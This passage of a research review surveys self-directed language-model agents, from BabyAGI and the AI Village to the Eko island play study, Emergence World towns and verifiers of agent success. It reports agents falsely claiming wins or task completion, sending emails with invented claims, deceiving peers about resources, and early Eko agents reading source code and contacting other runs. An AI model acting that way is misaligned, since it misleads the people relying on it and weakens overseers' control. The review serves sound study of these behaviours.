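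The list can also grow faster than the model finishes tasks. In round 2 the model finished one task, but the list still grew from 8 to 12, so the model must have added at least five. At that rate the list would have held 44 tasks after round 10. An accident seems to have prevented this. The reordering call has to write out the whole list in a single reply, and in rounds 2 to 4 the reply broke off partway through the twelfth item, probably at a length limit, so any later tasks were lost.

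LangChain's other example had no tools. The model planned to check the dew point, the air quality and the forecast for the next three months, and put the weather report itself last. It also stated a UV index of 5, which it could not look up. The drift would be harder to spot with a broader objective, such as making the world a better place, because almost any task could be said to serve it.

### How well the early agents worked

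Later in 2023, Yang, Yue and He tested AutoGPT-style agents on two existing benchmarks in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*. In WebShop, the agent is given a description and has to buy a matching product from a copy of part of Amazon's catalogue. In ALFWorld, it does household chores in a text-based simulation. They used 50 shopping tasks and 134 chores, and compared the agents with smaller models trained to imitate correct behaviour on each benchmark.

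| Agent | WebShop: bought something | WebShop: bought the right thing | ALFWorld: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in the loop | 68% | 24% | 48.5% |
| Claude in the loop | 96% | 14% | 8.2% |
| GPT-3.5 in the loop | 86% | 12% | 7.5% |
| Model trained for the task | 100% | 22.7% | 30.6% |

Yang and colleagues concluded that the loop had practical potential with GPT-4. The evidence is stronger in ALFWorld, since the gap in WebShop is less than one task out of 50. The language-model agents also had fewer steps per task than the trained models. The other two models often finished tasks incorrectly. In WebShop, Claude's agent bought something almost every time, but only about 15% of its purchases were right. In ALFWorld, it completed 79% of the chores by the benchmark's count but succeeded at only 8%.

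A person set each of these goals, so the scores measure how well an agent pursues a goal, not how well it chooses its subtasks. The same is true of GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing and other tools. *Eliza* (2025), which promotes a rival agent, lists AutoGPT at 15% on the easiest level, 0.6% on the middle one and zero on the hardest. GPT-4 without AutoGPT scored 10%, 2% and zero, so AutoGPT's loop seems to have helped only with easy questions. By October 2025, the best agent in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) answered 64.8% of GAIA's 165 public questions.

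### Getting stuck

Researchers soon had to write rules for when to give up on a run. The rules in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) include stopping when the agent keeps issuing nearly identical commands, or when it declares the task complete, even if it has done nothing.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives some idea of how common the first problem was. The researchers sorted small samples of failed runs by cause. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for more than a third of 31 failures by an agent built on a late-2023 version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by an agent built on o1, a later OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers.

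The problem persists. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) describes a web agent that had to reduce the price of a product in an online shop by 10%. The agent calculated the new price and entered it correctly, but instead of saving the change, it kept reducing the price until step 30. Ten successive 10% cuts would reduce a $100 price to about $35.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a limit on the number of steps, an alarm for when nothing has changed for a while, and a check for repeated commands. If $a_i$ is the command at step $i$ with all its details, and $h$ turns it into a short code, the program reports a loop by step $t$ when

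$$\exists\, i < j \le t:\quad h(a_i) = h(a_j) \ \text{ and }\ j - i \le W$$

That is, the same command has occurred twice within $W$ steps. Applied to BabyAGI's task titles, this check would catch the second search for wind speeds if $W$ is at least 5. It would probably miss the price cuts, because each one enters a different number. It would also miss most of the weather run, where the tasks kept changing but nobody needed them.

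### Agents that wake on a schedule

The two original programs are now mainly of historical interest. AutoGPT's developers no longer maintain the security of the classic version, and Nakajima's original BabyAGI is in an archive dated September 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *BabyAGI* page. But the idea of a program that turns an objective into tasks and prompts itself to do them has lasted. Wooldridge, Bagoly and colleagues (2025), in *Fetch.ai*, credit AutoGPT with turning the passive chatbot into software that takes the initiative, which agent researchers had hoped for since the 1980s.

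BabyAGI starts when someone runs it, but always-on agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, also wake on a schedule and look for something to do. Suppose a user has told such an agent to keep her travel plans in order. When it next wakes, it finds an email from the airline about a later flight, so it gives itself the task of checking whether the hotel will still let her in. She didn't ask for that check, but it follows from her instruction, just as the file of links followed from the goal of AutoGPT's user. The timer determines when the agent acts, but the user's standing instruction still supplies the purpose, which is not the case for Eko and other language-model agents left without a task.

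An agent that wakes every half hour, or 48 times a day, may have nothing useful to do most of those times, so it needs a way to decide that no task is worth starting. BabyAGI's prompt would suit such an agent poorly because it always called for new tasks.

### A week of games in the AI Village

The AI Village is a public experiment in which language-model agents work in weekday sessions. Each agent has its own computer and internet access, and they share a group chat. The organisers assign a broad goal every one to four weeks, and the agents work out the details. According to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, there were 16 such goals between April and December 2025.

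One goal was to complete as many games as possible in a week. Seven agents had three hours a day for five days and could play any game they found, but Binksmith reports in *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* that they won none.

| Agent | What it chose | How it fared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Minesweeper, all week | Never came close to winning, and spent a day and a half on a score sheet |
| Grok 4 | Chess, then Minesweeper | Finished nothing and struggled to format its commands |
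| Claude Opus 4.1 | Mahjong Solitaire, a strategy game, Sudoku | Claimed a win at Mahjong without matching a single pair |
| o3 | 2048, briefly | Spent the rest of the week looking for a spreadsheet |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | More than 19 games | Abandoned most of them as broken, but made some progress in a game that mainly requires waiting |
| Claude Opus 4 | Minesweeper, 2048, a word game | Claimed a false win at Minesweeper, then solved one of six word puzzles |
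| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chess, Solitaire, Sudoku, Minesweeper, then 2048 | Best score of 3,076 at 2048 |

According to Tekofsky's review, Opus 4 had the only "skillful" win, possibly in the word puzzle. The agents often misread the screen, so the result reflects these errors as well as their choices.

Still, the agents chose badly. GPT-5 picked Minesweeper within about a minute and stayed with it for a week without improving. Under a rule like the one in CURIOUS, it would have measured no progress and moved most of its practice to other games. Gemini switched games constantly, but usually because it blamed the software for its own misclicks. The best match was Opus 4 and 2048, a game with four controls in which even random moves get a player quite far. Sonnet then followed Opus 4 to 2048. When the organisers later repeated the exercise without letting agents share information, the agents stayed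 with the first game they picked.

OpenAI's o3 spent the week looking for a spreadsheet that probably never existed. Its memory was full of to-do items about the spreadsheet from before the games began, and when o3 received the new goal, it added the goal without deleting the old items. BabyAGI's list had the same weakness. Gemini had the opposite problem and lost an instruction it needed. The organisers had told it to assume that errors were its own, which helped for a while, but Gemini rewrote its notes so many times that the instruction disappeared.

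Agents from late 2025 were much better at staying on task. Tekofsky reports that GPT-5.2, unlike o3, had not abandoned its goals for spreadsheets. She cautions that the Village ran only one copy of each model, with one history, so its results can show that a behaviour happens but not how often.

More persistent agents can also take more actions toward a subgoal that nobody wanted. While working on goals about reducing poverty and promoting a game, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails. Most contained invented claims, such as partnerships with charities, and only a few dozen reached a real address. When agents were asked to perform acts of kindness over the holidays, they decided to send strangers thank-you notes, which some recipients considered spam.

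## Eko and other language-model agents left without a task

AutoGPT's users and the AI Village's organisers gave their agents a goal, and the agents worked out the steps. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave agents no goal and recorded what they did.

### Eighteen runs with nothing to do

Szeider told each agent in its prompt that it had "no external task" and could "do what you want". The prompt wasn't entirely neutral, since it also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and included an instruction to choose what to explore.

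Each run was a self-prompting loop of ten cycles. In each cycle, the model could save text to a memory, search what it had saved, or send a message to a human operator, who only replied. It ended each cycle with a private note to itself, and the program then called it again with that note and the history so far. It could not run code or change anything outside its memory.

Szeider ran six models three times each and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven runs, the agent gave itself a project and carried it out in stages. In four, it ran experiments on its own behaviour. In the other seven, it wrote philosophy about its own nature.

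| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Three of the six models chose the same kind of activity in all three of their runs. Randomly shuffling the 18 activity labels among the runs would produce that many consistent models only about 1% of the time. So the choice of activity probably depends on the model, though three runs per model is very few.

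One o3 agent decided to build a knowledge base and started with how ants find routes. Ants mark good paths with a scent, and programmers have copied this in search algorithms. The agent proposed adding a second scent to mark bad paths, worked out some of the mathematics, and wrote a program to test the idea. Since it could not run the program, it traced the code step by step in text and found four bugs.

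A Gemini agent tested whether it could predict its own behaviour. It predicted that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator about predictability. Instead, it began by reading its notes about itself, so it switched to the easier task of predicting whether its first action would use its memory or contact the operator.

An Opus 4.1 agent began with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks are replaced. It applied the puzzle to its own identity and went on to theories of consciousness. Late in the run, it asked the operator how one could win their interaction. The operator answered that the interaction was not an infinite game "since I'm mortal", and the agent then wrote about how limits create meaning.

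As that answer shows, these agents were not entirely alone. Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 and Gemini sent between five and eight messages per run on average, while o3 sent fewer than one. The models that wrote most about themselves also messaged the operator most, and some of the operator's answers encouraged this self-focus. The set-up may have encouraged it too, because an agent that can only write notes and messages has little to investigate besides itself.

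Szeider attributes the patterns to training on human text rather than to self-awareness. He notes that no agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session. This is weak evidence about what such agents would do elsewhere, because the runs were short and the tools gave the agents almost no means of trying either.

### A small model that has to write its own tasks

*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) made goal generation a compulsory step, whereas Szeider's agents could spend a cycle just reflecting. Its agent, which uses the small 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, starts each run by reading any message from the user and writing itself a task. Then it plans, writes code, looks at the result and repeats until it has finished. It can list, read and write files, and it can save notes to a file that is kept for the next run. Its prompt also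 includes instructions to be curious and explore its surroundings.

The agent carried out clear instructions well. When told to solve the task in a certain file, it opened the file, solved the task and wrote the answer to another file. The folder it worked in contained its source code. When the team asked what the user of "the program modeling an agent" would request next, it found the list of requests in the code and answered correctly. But it failed on questions about itself, apparently because it did not connect the word "you" in those questions with the program in the folder.

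Eko also solved the tasks it wrote for itself, but the tasks it chose were standard exercises for people learning to program. Left alone for several runs, it made a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker and several programs that test for square numbers. The team attributes these choices to the model's training data.

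The agent sometimes proposed the same task in the next run because it had finished the task without recording it, or had recorded the answer without the question. BabyAGI searched twice for the same wind speeds for a similar reason. The agent's tasks were most varied when it was instructed to save each task together with what it did and the outcome. It looked around the folder only when instructed to explore, and then it often read the same files repeatedly. When a user asked for more novelty, it complied in the next run, but it did not save the request and soon returned to its earlier behavior.

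Nachkov and colleagues report observations rather than measurements, and results from such a small model are weak evidence of what larger ones would choose. They think the underlying problem is that developers train language models to solve tasks but hardly ever to come up with them. They plan to train agents directly to manage their memory and pick worthwhile tasks.

### Thirteen agents on an island

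In *Is this machine playing?*, Nathan Cloos, Antonio Norelli and colleagues at MIT gave a much stronger model control of a body on a simulated island. Their agent, Eko, is Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7. The island has hills of various heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Eko receives the position, size and colour of everything on the island as text, with no images. It can move, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw objects. If it throws the rock hard enough, the impact creates new cubes, but this isn't in the instructions.

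Thirteen copies of Eko each spent 30 hours alone on identical islands. The surrounding program divided the time into hours:

1. **Begin.** The program sends the single word "Begin", and Eko reads its files.
2. **Continue.** Whenever Eko ends its turn, an automatic message replies: "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do."
3. **Save.** Five minutes before the hour is up, the program tells Eko to update its memory files.
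4. **Reset.** The program clears the conversation and puts every object on the island back where it started. Only Eko's files survive.

One of these files is a log of events, and another holds facts and techniques. Eko can also save programs it has written, such as one that lays out cubes in the shape of a Christmas tree. The model's parameters never change, so anything an agent learns has to be stored in its files.

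The team introduced the hourly reset because agents that ran without it became less active after a few hours and often ended up idle. Some of the persistence over 30 hours therefore comes from the program around the model.

### Towers, sports and a cancelled record

Agent 9 tried to reach the Spire, the highest point on the island, in its first hour and failed. In the second hour it put the rock on a neighbouring summit, stacked two cubes on the rock, climbed up and jumped across to the Spire. Later it spelled "EKO" on the ground with 31 cubes, most of them made by throwing the rock. After losing the ring in the ocean, it built a heart in memory of the ring. When a reset brought the ring back, the agent used it as a basketball hoop and bowled the rock at ten cubes. It spent most of the second half of its run laying out stars, sundials and constellations.

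The other runs went differently, although all 13 began from the same state. Eight agents reached the Spire, one of them only in its last hour. Four built towers of ten cubes or more. Agent 12 never stepped onto a raised platform and instead drew a new figure on the ground almost every hour, including an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat. At the start of each hour, it read the list of figures it had already made and picked something that wasn't on it. This list was enough to prevent the kind of repetition seen in Nachkov and colleagues' agent.

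Infobae's *Una IA construyó templos y rituales propios tras pasar 30 horas sola* (2026) describes two more of the runs. One agent built a temple with an obelisk and an altar, fell into the ocean, and interpreted its return to the centre of the island as the end of a pilgrimage. Another announced that it would build a henge like Stonehenge. When a tower it had built fell down, it arranged three of the fallen blocks and called the result "Hubris".

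Agent 10 taught itself to juggle by throwing cubes straight up and picking them out of the air. When its program reported 10 successful cycles with two cubes, the agent saved this as a breakthrough and built a monument to it. It then tried 50 cycles, and the program reported complete success in 2.4 seconds, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down. The agent noticed the contradiction and worked out that its test for success had been counting cubes the program grabbed just after letting go, while they were still within reach. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

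### How a language model scored the play

The researchers argue that much of this behaviour meets criteria that scholars have used to identify play in people and animals. They look for four signs: the agent invents unnecessary rules, repeats an activity with changes, treats objects as something else, and drops or changes its goals freely. For example, agent 1 surrounded a monument with eight cubes and tried to hop around it without touching the ground. Agent 10 laid out a clock face and, at four in the afternoon real time, stood as its hour hand.

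To compare models, the team ran Eko on two smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for ten hours each, and used the first ten hours of the Opus 4.7 runs. The judge, Claude Opus 5, received the transcripts and memory files of three runs at a time, one per model, with the models' names removed. It picked out episodes and scored each from 0 to 100 on each of the four signs, using examples of human play as reference points. For invented rules, moving a ball towards a target scores 0, requiring exactly three bounces before each attempt scores 50, and following a whole system of boundaries, lines and restarts scores 100. Announcing a game doesn't count unless the agent plays it.

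Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Haiku on every sign. But each agent's score is the sum over all its episodes, so it depends on how many episodes the judge found as well as how playful each one was. An agent with five episodes scored at 60 gets 300, while one with a single perfect episode gets 100. A more capable model that gets more done in ten hours would therefore score higher even if its games were no richer.

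A single judge from the same company as the players is also a weak basis for the scores. Szeider had his six models rate, from 1 to 10, how much conscious experience the agent in each run seemed to have, and the same run could score anywhere from 1 to 9 depending on which model rated it. Play is easier to observe than experience, and the reference examples should help, but it would be useful to know whether a different judge would rank the agents in the same order.

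### Are thirty hours on the island worth anything?

The team then set goals for the agents and compared the 13 experienced agents with 13 new ones that used the same model but had blank memory files. Each agent had one hour for each goal, in a fresh copy of the island.

| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | No time on the island |
|---|---|---|
| As many five-cube towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two (best: 16) | 2 of 13 built more than two (best: 6) |
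| As many objects as possible on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| A cube thrown onto the Spire without climbing anything | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| The tallest tower | About the same overall, but two agents managed only 4 cubes | Every agent managed more than 4 cubes |

If experience made no difference, a gap as wide as 8 to 2 would appear in about 4% of such comparisons. Most of the other results are in the same direction.

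The island starts with twelve cubes, which is enough for two towers of five. To build a third, an agent has to know that throwing the rock makes more cubes. One new agent discovered this during its hour, after it had built two towers, declared that the maximum, and gone off to explore. When it carried the rock down from a ledge, it noticed an extra cube nearby and threw the rock to see whether more would appear. It ended up with at least five towers, although it knocked one over twice.

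### Deleting what an agent had written

Everything an agent has learned is in its files, so the team could remove a piece of knowledge by deleting every mention of it. They did this to one agent at a time, then ran the original and the edited copy five times on each of the four goals.

Agent 2 lost its notes about making cubes with the rock. It went from six towers to two, the number the original twelve cubes allow, and did about as well as before on the other goals. Agent 1 lost its notes about throwing in mid-jump, and the time it needed to land a cube on the Spire rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. Its score for getting objects onto the Spire went up, apparently because it returned to carrying and placing them, which is slower but more reliable.

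These edits are good evidence that the written notes cause the improvement, at least in the agents the team selected, but they don't show that play was the best way to obtain the notes. The new agents had spent no time on the island, so comparing against them can't separate the effect of play from that of other practice. Agents that had spent 30 hours on assigned building tasks, or had systematically tested every command, might have learned as much or more. In an interview with ČT24's *AI krabi prozkoumávali svůj virtuální svět. Chovali se jako zvídavé děti*, Cloos calls the results causal evidence that Eko's play shares some basic mechanisms with play in people and animals. Supporting that claim would require a comparison with agents that had practised for just as long without playing.

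### A throw that nobody had planned

The researchers had hidden the rock's ability to make cubes for the agents to find. They did not know about the throw in mid-jump, which six agents discovered. The Spire is 20 units high, and a throw from the ground falls short of it even at full speed. The simulator computes the velocity of a thrown cube roughly as

$$v_{\text{cube}} = v_{\text{throw}} + v_{\text{lift}} + \lambda\, v_{\text{Eko}}$$

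where $v_{\text{lift}}$ is a fixed upward push and $\lambda$ is the share of Eko's own velocity that the cube keeps. If Eko is still rising when it throws, the last term is added to the others. In agent 9's notes, a gentle throw from the ground peaked at a height of about 8.8, and the same throw during a jump peaked at 25.6.

Agent 9 then tested its explanation. If a cube keeps some of the thrower's velocity, a cube thrown while the thrower is falling should peak lower than one thrown from the ground. Agent 9 tried this, and the cube peaked at 8.1.

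The designers were surprised because none of them had noticed that the rule the agents found was already in the program. They had described the island to another coding assistant, OpenAI's Codex, which wrote the code and added the last term without being asked. Finding such a rule is still useful, since large programs contain many of them, and an agent that tries things at random moments may find ones that a person with a plan would miss.

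### Notes that were wrong

Agent 7's memory contained the false belief that placing cubes was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them into position instead. This belief made agent 7 one of the worst tower builders in its group, even though it knew how to make cubes. When the team deleted the belief, the agent's towers became significantly taller.

Agent 12 had once measured a jump and concluded that it lifted Eko by about two centimetres. It marked this as "verified" and advised its future self that climbing was a dead end, although the other agents routinely jumped onto platforms. The advice kept agent 12 from trying again, so it never found evidence that the note was wrong. A robot arm that chose modules as CURIOUS does would still occasionally practise a hopeless skill, because every module gets a minimum share of practice. Eko has no comparable mechanism.

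The memory template told agents to separate what they had verified from what they only suspected, and to rewrite anything they had disproved, but they rarely deleted anything and their files kept growing. One agent decided that the ring flew further than cubes because of its aerodynamic shape, although the island has no air resistance. Different agents made different mistakes, so the team suggests letting them share notes, which could expose a false belief that only one of them holds.

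### How free Eko was

On the replay page for *Is this machine playing?*, the researchers write that Eko had "a curious disposition and no goal". They supplied the disposition in a persona file that describes Eko as an agent that is naturally curious, gets bored easily and loves exploring and learning. Eko's curiosity is therefore specified in a prompt rather than computed as a reward. The main instructions tell Eko to do whatever it wants and not to waste time in an endless exchange with the automatic messages. Eko could not end the run, but it could rest, and some agents did so by answering a few of those messages with a single full stop.

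To see how much the persona mattered, the team ran five agents without it and cut their main instructions to a line about the workspace and a pointer to the island's commands. These agents took up about the same range of activities as the original 13. This is good evidence that the persona file was not necessary, although the team counted kinds of activity and did not score how playful they were.

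Some influence remained even in these runs. The agent still received automatic instructions to do whatever it wanted, and its memory files still came with templates. The template for facts includes instructions to label each one as verified or as a hypothesis, and to note what would confirm or refute it. In Infobae, Norelli says that Eko has quite a scientific attitude. The template may have encouraged this attitude, which the team could test by giving some agents an empty file.

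The choice of model made a much bigger difference than the persona. The team ran five agents on GPT-5.5, using Codex, and five on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, using that company's coding assistant. All ten had the full instructions and the persona file, which told them they were curious and easily bored. They still did far fewer kinds of things than the agents on Opus 4.7, so the persona was evidently not enough to make them explore. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, none of the Kimi agents laid out a pattern on the ground, and only one of the ten reported reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents spent much of their time tidying their files or resting.

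The coding assistant changed along with the model in this comparison, and each assistant has its own built-in instructions, which may explain some of the difference. The result is also somewhat at odds with Szeider's, where GPT-5 was one of the most industrious models when left alone. But GPT-5.5 is a later model, and the two settings have little in common, so a model that readily sets itself writing projects may not climb hills.

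In early runs, before the team had properly isolated the agents, some read the island's source code or found other runs and began interacting with them. Others inferred from the names of nearby folders that they were in an experiment and wrote notes about what it might be testing. The team stopped this and argues that self-directed agents need settings built for safe exploration.

It is still unclear whether any of this is play in a deeper sense. Eunice Yiu, who studies cognition at the University of California, Berkeley, admired the work but asked for stronger evidence of the mental processes behind the behaviour. According to UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks*, she told MIT Technology Review that the models may be playing but that the paper does not establish it. The researchers don't claim to have identified the mechanism. They describe what the agents did and leave aside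 whether Eko enjoyed it. Human writing contains many descriptions of games, monuments and rituals, so a model trained on it could produce the same behaviour by imitating people at play. The researchers reply that memorised examples can't explain everything, because the agents learned new things about an island that did not exist when the model was trained. This is a fair reply for the physics, but it is weaker for the temple and the hour hand, which taught the agents nothing that the later tests measured.

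### Five worlds that differed only in their models

Eko was always alone, whereas *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put groups of ten agents in simulated towns for 15 days. The team built five copies of the town that differed only in the language model behind the agents. Four copies used a single model each, and the fifth mixed all four models. The town has more than 40 places to visit, and the agents can use over 120 commands, for things like writing in a diary, publishing a blog post, lending money, hugging or punching. They can also propose laws and vote on them at the town hall.

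These agents had more direction than Eko, though nobody told them what to do with their days. Each had a role, such as scientist or conflict mediator, along with a constitution that banned theft, violence, arson and deception. They also had a supply of energy, and died if it ran out.

| Model | Agents alive after 15 days | Actions that broke a ban, in a town of its own | The same rate in the mixed town | Confirmed deceptions in its own town |
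|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% | 0.04% | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% | 0.4% | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0 |

The rates cover punches, thefts and arson. Fortune (2026) reports that the Grok town had 183 crimes and died out within four days. The GPT-5-mini town also died out, though its agents committed few crimes and cast no votes. An agent can die only from lack of energy or by a vote, so these agents must have run out of energy.

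The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour, and added 32 articles to the constitution. They committed no crimes of the kinds in the table, but their town had the most confirmed deceptions. Typically, an agent said it had run out of credits and would soon shut down, and asked others for one, when the town's records showed that it still had some. Akkil and colleagues found these cases by having a language model flag suspicious statements and then checking each one against the records. The checks were needed because the model also flagged agents for truthfully reporting thefts.

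Three agents survived in the mixed town. Its three Grok agents broke the rules about a tenth as often as Grok agents did among themselves, which the team attributes to the calmer agents around them. But company can't fully explain how an agent behaves, because two of the town's three Gemini agents committed 216 of its 237 crimes and the third committed three.

Some activities that agents chose for themselves there resemble Eko's. One Claude agent analysed 2,110 recorded actions, published a statistical article on aggression and scientific output in the town, and gave probabilities for four predictions so that someone could score them later. It cited earlier articles by other agents, including the town's other Claude agent. It also laid bricks for a monument to the agents that had died.

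Each town's figures come from a single run. The team repeated each set-up several times and says the overall outcome stayed the same while the numbers varied. They also used the cheaper versions of most companies' models, so the results do not rank the companies' best models. But the towns had the same roles, rules and starting supplies, and their crime figures already differed within the first week.

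## How an agent checks that it has finished a task it set itself

When one system writes a task, attempts it and checks the result, a single misunderstanding can affect all three stages. Suppose an agent practising customer service for an online shop sets itself the task of exchanging a customer's water bottle for a larger one. It wrongly assumes that the command for returning an item also sends a replacement. It calls that command, then runs a test it wrote, which checks only whether the database lists the bottle as returned. The test passes and the agent records a success, but the customer will not get a new bottle.

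A person who sets a task can also make mistakes, but usually not the same ones as the agent, so a check is more likely to expose the problem. A verifier's usefulness therefore depends on its independence from the agent as well as its accuracy.

### Six kinds of verifier

Agents that set their own goals use roughly six kinds of verifier, listed here from most to least independent.

| Verifier | Example | What it shares with the agent |
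|---|---|---|
| Coded test on the world's state | Distance check in CURIOUS | Nothing, if a person wrote it |
| Executed program | Python interpreter in Absolute Zero | The program it runs, which the agent wrote |
| Learned reward model | Success classifier in IMAGINE | Training examples from the agent's own attempts |
| Separate language-model call | Judge in Voyager | Often the same model, with the same gaps in knowledge |
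| Vote among the agent's own answers | Labels in R-Zero | Everything except random variation between answers |
| The agent's own notes | Memory files in Eko | Everything, since reading a note checks nothing |

The order changes if the agent writes the check itself. The water-bottle test reads the shop's real database but checks for the wrong thing. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) describes a system in which language models write tasks for copies of websites, along with a program to check the result of each task. One task is to sort a list of apartments by price and give the name and price of the first. The program always gives the same verdict on the same result, but its criteria come from a language model.

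Even a fallible verifier can be much better than none, as Voyager's 73% drop in items without its judge suggests.

### How many recorded successes are false

Let $p$ be the share of attempts that really succeed. The verifier wrongly accepts a share $f$ of the failed attempts and wrongly rejects a share $m$ of the successful ones. Out of all attempts, $(1-p)f$ are failures that it accepts and $p(1-m)$ are successes that it accepts. The share of accepted completions that are false is therefore

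$$\frac{(1-p)f}{(1-p)f + p(1-m)}$$

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts at goals it reaches 20% of the time, and the verifier is wrong about 10% of successes and 10% of failures. It accepts 180 of the 200 successes and 80 of the 800 failures, so 80 of the 260 recorded completions, or 31%, are false. With the same verifier, other success rates give these results:

| True success rate | Genuine completions per 1,000 attempts | False completions per 1,000 attempts | Share of the record that is false |
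|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 720 | 20 | 3% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 10% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 31% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 68% |

An agent that moves on to harder goals therefore fills its record with more false successes, even if its verifier is as accurate as before. To keep the false share at 31% when the success rate drops from 20% to 5%, the false-acceptance rate must fall from 10% to about 2%. Reducing false rejections helps much less. At a 20% success rate, a verifier that never rejected a real success would still leave 29% of the record false.

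*VeriCUA* (2026), a paper on verifying agents that operate computers, shows this effect in one of the verifiers it tests, a set of automatically generated checks. On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, this verifier accepted 25.9% of failed attempts, and 29% of its acceptances were wrong. On ScienceBoard, which uses scientific software, it accepted only 21.7% of failed attempts, but 49% of its acceptances were wrong. The published rates imply that the agents succeeded in about 44% of the OSWorld attempts but only 24% of the ScienceBoard ones.

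The false-acceptance rate can depend on difficulty. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that agents made more false claims of success on easier tasks, where they declared themselves finished after very little exploration. Harder goals may therefore add somewhat fewer false successes to the record than the table suggests. But the same paper gives a reason not to rely on an agent's own claim of success at all. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps, agents that explicitly announced completion did so in 75.8% of their failures. At that rate, even if an agent succeeded half the time and recorded every success, 43% of its recorded successes would be false.

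### What false successes do later

A false success does more harm once the agent builds on it. If 31% of the skills in a library don't work, there is only a 33% chance that three skills picked at random for a plan will all work. A false record of failure can also make the agent less likely to try again. One Eko agent had recorded that it could not place the rock, and it found out otherwise only when it happened to try again from higher ground.

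When an agent trains on its accepted attempts, it learns to repeat the mistakes its check missed. An agent that trains on the water-bottle exchange will use the return command more often, and its test will keep passing. Training on R-Zero's majority labels carries the same risk. False rejections do less damage to the record, but they can remove a good way of solving a task from the training data.

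False acceptances can also distort how the agent chooses goals. If the verifier accepts 10% of failures, an impossible goal will appear to be reached in 10% of attempts. Absolute Zero gives its task setter no reward for an impossible task because every attempt fails. With this verifier and eight attempts per task, the same rule would give an average reward of 0.47 for an impossible task, when the highest average possible for any task is about 0.65. Training would then reward the setter for continuing to write impossible tasks.

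### Language models as judges of agents

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models judge whether a web agent has completed a task. It contains 1,302 attempts by agents built on four models, with tasks from five existing benchmarks. Six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and written reasoning, and labelled each attempt as a success or a failure. Where two people labelled the same attempt, they agreed 89.3% of the time.

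The team then compared 12 language-model judges with the experts. They also compared the benchmarks' own coded rules. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Share of its acceptances that were right | Share of real successes it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Coded rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o, with a text description of the final page | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a screenshot of the final page | 69.4% | 76.3% |
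| Qwen2.5-VL, with a text description | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| NNetNav, an earlier judge design | 52.5% | 82.4% |

Every language-model judge was wrong about at least 30% of the attempts it accepted, so an agent trained on those attempts would be learning partly from failures. The coded rules accepted fewer failed attempts but rejected almost half of the successful ones. One rule expected the answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park.

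Many of the judges' errors came from accepting the agent's claims. In one attempt, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. In another, the task was to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. A judge that reads the agent's reasoning is therefore less independent than one that sees only the result.

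The experts' labels are also imperfect. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a re-check of 30 attempts from this dataset, which found that eight supposed successes were failures. In one, the agent had to find an item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one with a phone screenshot. If the labels are too generous, the judges may be even less reliable than their scores suggest.

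These judges used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer methods do better. *VeriCUA* inspects the application before it writes its checks, and it can abstain when the evidence is unclear. On OSWorld, it accepted 13.9% of failed attempts, while a judge based on a vision-language model accepted 27.9%. VeriCUA reached a decision on 78% of attempts, and 88.7% of those decisions were right. An agent could leave the other 22% out of its skill library until it has better evidence.

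### The gap between producing and verifying

Early work on self-correction gave reasons to doubt that a model can check an answer more easily than it can produce one. According to *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026), studies from 2024 found no consensus that models could reliably fix their mistakes without outside information, and trying to do so sometimes made their reasoning worse.

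Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied the question in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using 37 models and nine sets of problems, including Sudoku, mathematics and general knowledge. Their measure, *verifier gain*, is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the example with a 20% success rate, 69% of the accepted completions were genuine, so the gain is 49 percentage points. A verifier that accepts wrong answers at the same rate as right ones has a gain of zero, whatever that rate is.

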